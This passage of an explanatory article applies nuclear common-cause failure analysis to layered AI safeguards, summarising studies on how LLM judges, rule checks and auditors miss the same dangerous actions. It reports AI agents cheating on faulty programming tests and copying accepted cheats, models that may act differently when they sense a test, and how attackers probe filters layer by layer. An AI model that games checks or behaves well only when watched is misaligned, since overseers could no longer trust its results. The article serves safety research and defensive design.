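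The flooded switchboards correspond to something that several safeguards depend on. *Common Cause Failure*, a page on a personal website, applies the nuclear concept to groups of AI agents and identifies their shared underlying model as the main common cause. Agents that share a model also share its knowledge gaps and biases, and using different models is only a partial defense.

A human reviewer could be an even closer match to Fukushima. Two generators at Fukushima Daiichi survived the flood but could not deliver their power. Similarly, several monitors could all detect an attack but fail to stop it if they all alert one overworked person. The remedy is to protect the shared part or duplicate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a US think tank, listed watertight connections between emergency power and safety systems among the steps that could have prevented a major accident at Fukushima.

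The plant's designers also relied on tsunami records that were too short to include the worst case. AI developers face a similar problem when they teach models to resist attacks, because they need examples of attacks that work. If a company uses the same known attacks to train its model, build its filters and test the whole system, every layer may be unprepared for the same new attack, and the tests won't reveal it. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

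The comparison has limits. Engineers could check the height of each switchboard on a plan against an estimated water level, but nobody has a scale of AI ability that shows where each safeguard will fail. AI safeguards are also easier to repair. A filter that misses one attack can still stop the next, and its developers can update it within days, whereas a flooded generator is unusable during the emergency.

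### Attackers, interactions and partial overlap

Unlike a tsunami, an attacker can search for weak points. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim for the weakest point in each. A capable enough attacker might get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Ordinary firewalls and antivirus software, for example, won't stop government hackers who know of flaws that nobody else has found. Against such an attacker, one very secure layer could be better than many weak ones.

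Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can overstate the protection they give against attackers who learn from each attempt. Suppose two filters each let through one attack in 100, independently. Random attacks would pass both about once in 10,000 tries. But if attackers can see which filter blocked them, they need only about 100 tries to find a trick that beats the first filter, and another 100 to find one that beats the second. If the two tricks work in combination, the attackers have beaten both filters in about 200 tries, and they can reuse the attack.

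Layers still have some value against attackers because they can slow an attack, use up the attacker's resources and alert the defenders, as OscarD acknowledges. Companies can also hide which layer blocked an attempt. A single layer secure enough to rely on may not exist, since any argument for its security could contain an unnoticed mistake. The objection is weaker for accidents, where nobody is looking for the holes, but it applies fully if an AI system deliberately works against its own safeguards, because the system is then the attacker.

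Kroll and colleagues raise a different objection, that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random. They also criticize risk estimates that multiply the small failure probabilities of individual parts, and they are right whenever the parts share a cause of failure. The model itself is easier to defend because it allows failures in different layers to have a common cause, and Dung and Mai use it to study such failures.

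But Kroll and colleagues also argue that accidents can happen when every part works as intended, which fits the Swiss cheese model less well. At Unit 1, safety circuits closed the condenser's valves when the circuits lost power, which made the reactor harder to cool. Every safety layer a company adds to an AI system creates more interactions of this kind to check.

Correlated layers are still worth having unless the second misses everything the first misses. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of dangerous cases, and the second misses 60% of those that get past the first. Then 6% get through both, which is better than 10% but six times the 1% that a company would calculate by assuming the layers were independent. A company that believed the 1% figure might release a system it would otherwise have held back.

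## What have measurements shown about AI safeguards failing together?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that safeguards built from language models tend to miss the same cases, even when different companies made the models. A safeguard that works differently, such as a list of fixed rules, seems much less likely to miss those same cases. The second finding comes mainly from one study, which could not confirm that rules and language models fail independently.

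### Fixed rules and AI judges

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in a single command, so many companies check each action before it runs. Some checks search the action's text for forbidden patterns. Others use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the action and decides whether to allow it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested how often these checks miss the same dangerous actions.

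Yang collected 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a good safeguard should block. Five checks assessed every action: a set of 174 fixed rules, three AI judges from Anthropic (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5).

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed about 6 actions (1.1%), but they both missed 29 (5.2%). Opus missed about half of the actions that Haiku missed.

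The rules missed 13.4%, more than either of these judges. But only 7 actions, or 1.3%, got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Pairing Opus with the rules instead of with Haiku cut joint misses by three quarters.

| Pair of checks | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
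| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 |

The last column is Yang's measure of how much a combination of checks is worth. It gives the number of independent layers, each with the combination's average miss rate, that would let through the same share of dangerous actions:

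number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

The average is a geometric mean, which is 10.5% for Haiku and Opus. Their score is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.3, so a company that installed both judges would get the protection of about 1.3 independent ones. Two judges with equal miss rates that always failed together would score exactly 1. If their miss rates differed, the score would be somewhat above 1 even with complete overlap, so Yang reports that minimum next to each score.

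These figures depend on how one counts a third possible answer, "review", which passes the action to a person. The table counts it as a catch, which is reasonable if someone competent looks at every such action, but an overworked reviewer might approve some without checking them properly. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its own miss rate is 1.4% if those count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Switching between the two counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

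On the stricter count, the three Claude judges together missed 32 dangerous actions. A fourth judge, GPT-5.5, caught 13 of them, while the rules caught 28.

Making one check more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Yang added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. This fits Dung and Mai's advice to value unusual weaknesses over accuracy alone.

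### Where the rules stop helping

One of Yang's three collections of actions covers areas that the default rules were not written for, such as cloud identity, databases and software supply chains. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in that collection, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. Even if two checks make errors independently, one that misses half of the dangerous actions will also miss about half of those the other check misses.

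The two better results also overstate how well the rules work, because developers had tuned the rules on one of those collections and patched them when cases in the other exposed a gap. Yang also developed the rules, so a test by another team would be valuable.

Yang ran the checks on a set of 558 risky code snippets that other researchers had assembled. The rules missed 431 of them, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of a judge and the rules scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but they were only about halfway to independence.

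Yang also tried to establish independence formally and failed. To pass the test, a pair had to show that a miss by the rules changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two in either direction. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests, and three of the four had too little data to pass even if there had been no association. For the rules and GPT-5.5, which both missed only two actions, the data were consistent with anything from a threefold fall in the odds to a tenfold rise. Yang writes that the study detected no coupling, which is a weaker claim than independence.

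Yang's experiment also didn't include anyone trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, so a score near 2 is weak evidence of protection against the kind of adversary that OscarD describes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against adversaries. They found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 in fifteen of the 21 pairs, about the same as the 0.62 between repeat runs with no safeguard. The difficulty of the cases accounted for 71% of the association among those fifteen pairs, so the experiment could not show whether the safeguards shared a weakness of their own or were independent.

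### Different models, similar mistakes

Using judges from different companies helped only a little in Yang's data. On the stricter count, two Claude judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and a Claude judge with GPT-5.5 was equivalent to 1.34 to 1.44. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

A company may also get less model variety than it asked for. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the log field recording which model had replied.

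In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and they varied the model and the vendor separately. A program scored the results, so no judge's errors could affect them. When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that either of them failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the association between their failures. Using a different model from a different company made no significant further difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

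Larger surveys suggest that the problem grows as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

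The 33% baseline is low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend, since the best models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The statistic covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model would have caught the first one's error.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models with a score that is zero when two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

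Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta as correct 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. The bias persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Similarity also weakened weak-to-strong generalization, one of the training methods that Dung and Mai examined. A stronger model gained more from a weaker supervisor when the two made different mistakes.

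Both surveys used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly exam-style questions. Yang's judges are newer and performed a real safety task, but they also overlapped heavily.

### Hard cases and shared flaws

Two judges may miss the same action because it would fool almost any judge, which is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Or the judges may share a flaw, perhaps from learning the same falsehood in overlapping training data. A company might avoid the shared flaw by adding a judge with different training, but that judge would probably still struggle with an action whose text doesn't reveal the danger. To catch such an action, the company would need a check with access to more information.

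Yang estimated how much of the overlap came from difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang rated every action by how many of the other checks missed it, then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint failure these ratings explained. When the ratings used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the excess, or 62% on the stricter count. When they also included the rules, the shares fell to 32% and 48%. It isn't possible to tell from the data which ratings measure difficulty correctly.

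A deeper problem with using other judges to measure difficulty is that a shared flaw can look like difficulty. If all four judges have the same blind spot, they will all miss an action that falls in it, and the action will be rated difficult. The opposite error is also possible, because two or three other checks give only a crude rating, and any difficulty it misses looks like a shared flaw. Separating the two would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from similar models, or an experiment that changes one suspected cause at a time.

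Yang tested one suspected cause of joint failures, the use of encoded or indirect commands to hide what an action does. These disguises didn't make two judges more likely to fail together, and if anything made it less likely. But no pair of judges jointly missed more than three of the disguised actions, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of why more capable models are more similar. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, two agents failed together less often when the second used a different model, which suggests that copies of one model share flaws that the general difficulty of the work doesn't explain.

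Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this does not as easily explain why the models' errors were more correlated than people's. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but could not separate their effects.

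Behavioral tests of AI models may also share a weakness if models can tell they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute cites models' growing awareness of being tested as one reason to interpret its own sabotage tests cautiously. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, argues that a model capable of deceiving its testers could behave well when it suspects a test and differently once in use. Several such tests would then add little assurance, because the same suspicion could affect them all.

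### Beta factors for agents and auditors

Two papers from 2026 use the beta factor from nuclear and industrial engineering. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three AI agents that read chemical safety pages and vote on which hazard warnings apply. The agents used models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and each read the pages for nine substances ten times. The best agent never failed, the middle one failed 7 times and the worst 30 times. The vote failed once, when a server error had removed one agent and the other two disagreed.

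Tunctürk and colleagues had no measurement of the common-cause share, so they tried values from 0 to 1. With a nearly perfect voting program, their upper estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase is small because they define the share as a fraction of the best agent's failures, and the best agent rarely fails. Most of the risk in their model comes from the two weaker agents outvoting it.

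The voting program mattered more, because if it failed 5% of the time, the group would be hardly better than the middle agent alone. The program is a shared part, like the flooded switchboards at Fukushima Daiichi. Voting protected the system from its worst agent but had no clear advantage over using the best agent alone. The study covered only nine substances, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about these models.

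*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Here beta is the fraction of an auditor's misses that come from components it shares with the system it audits, such as the underlying model. The estimate is based on an earlier finding that nine LLM judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, beta is about 0.46, whereas an international safety standard gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of diverse design.

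With a beta of 0.46, about 4.6% of faults would escape no matter how many such auditors a company added. A single auditor that missed faults independently of the audited system would let only 1% through. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat 4.6% as an upper limit because some of the correlation among the judges may come from hard cases instead of shared components. They assumed most of their other inputs, including a beta of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family.

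Yang's results happen to give the same beta, 0.46, when Haiku's and Opus's individual miss rates and their joint miss rate of 5.2% are put into the formula for backup generators. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two sets of judges did different tasks, and this figure also mixes difficulty with shared flaws. But it is about 55 times the 0.0083 that Ma and Kvarfordt estimated for pairs of US emergency diesel generators failing to start, so a designer who assumed that AI judges were as independent as those generators would greatly underestimate how often the judges fail together.

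### Failures that spread

A common cause acts on several components directly, but a failure can also start in one component and spread to others. Both happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where the flood was a common cause and hydrogen spread from Unit 3 to Unit 4. Some of the joint failures in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment may also have spread from the first agent to the second, which worked from what the first handed over.

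Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed, and they were told not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams where agents could see each other's earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

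The experiments also contained a common cause. In the first round, before the agents had any teammates' work to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Among agents with no earlier work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't. Deleting the sentence would remove that cause, but it wouldn't stop agents from copying a cheat they had already seen.

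Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem, so the behavior didn't always carry over to a new task.

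An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Separating components can therefore matter as much as making them different, and a team could start by removing rejected work from the shared record. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them.
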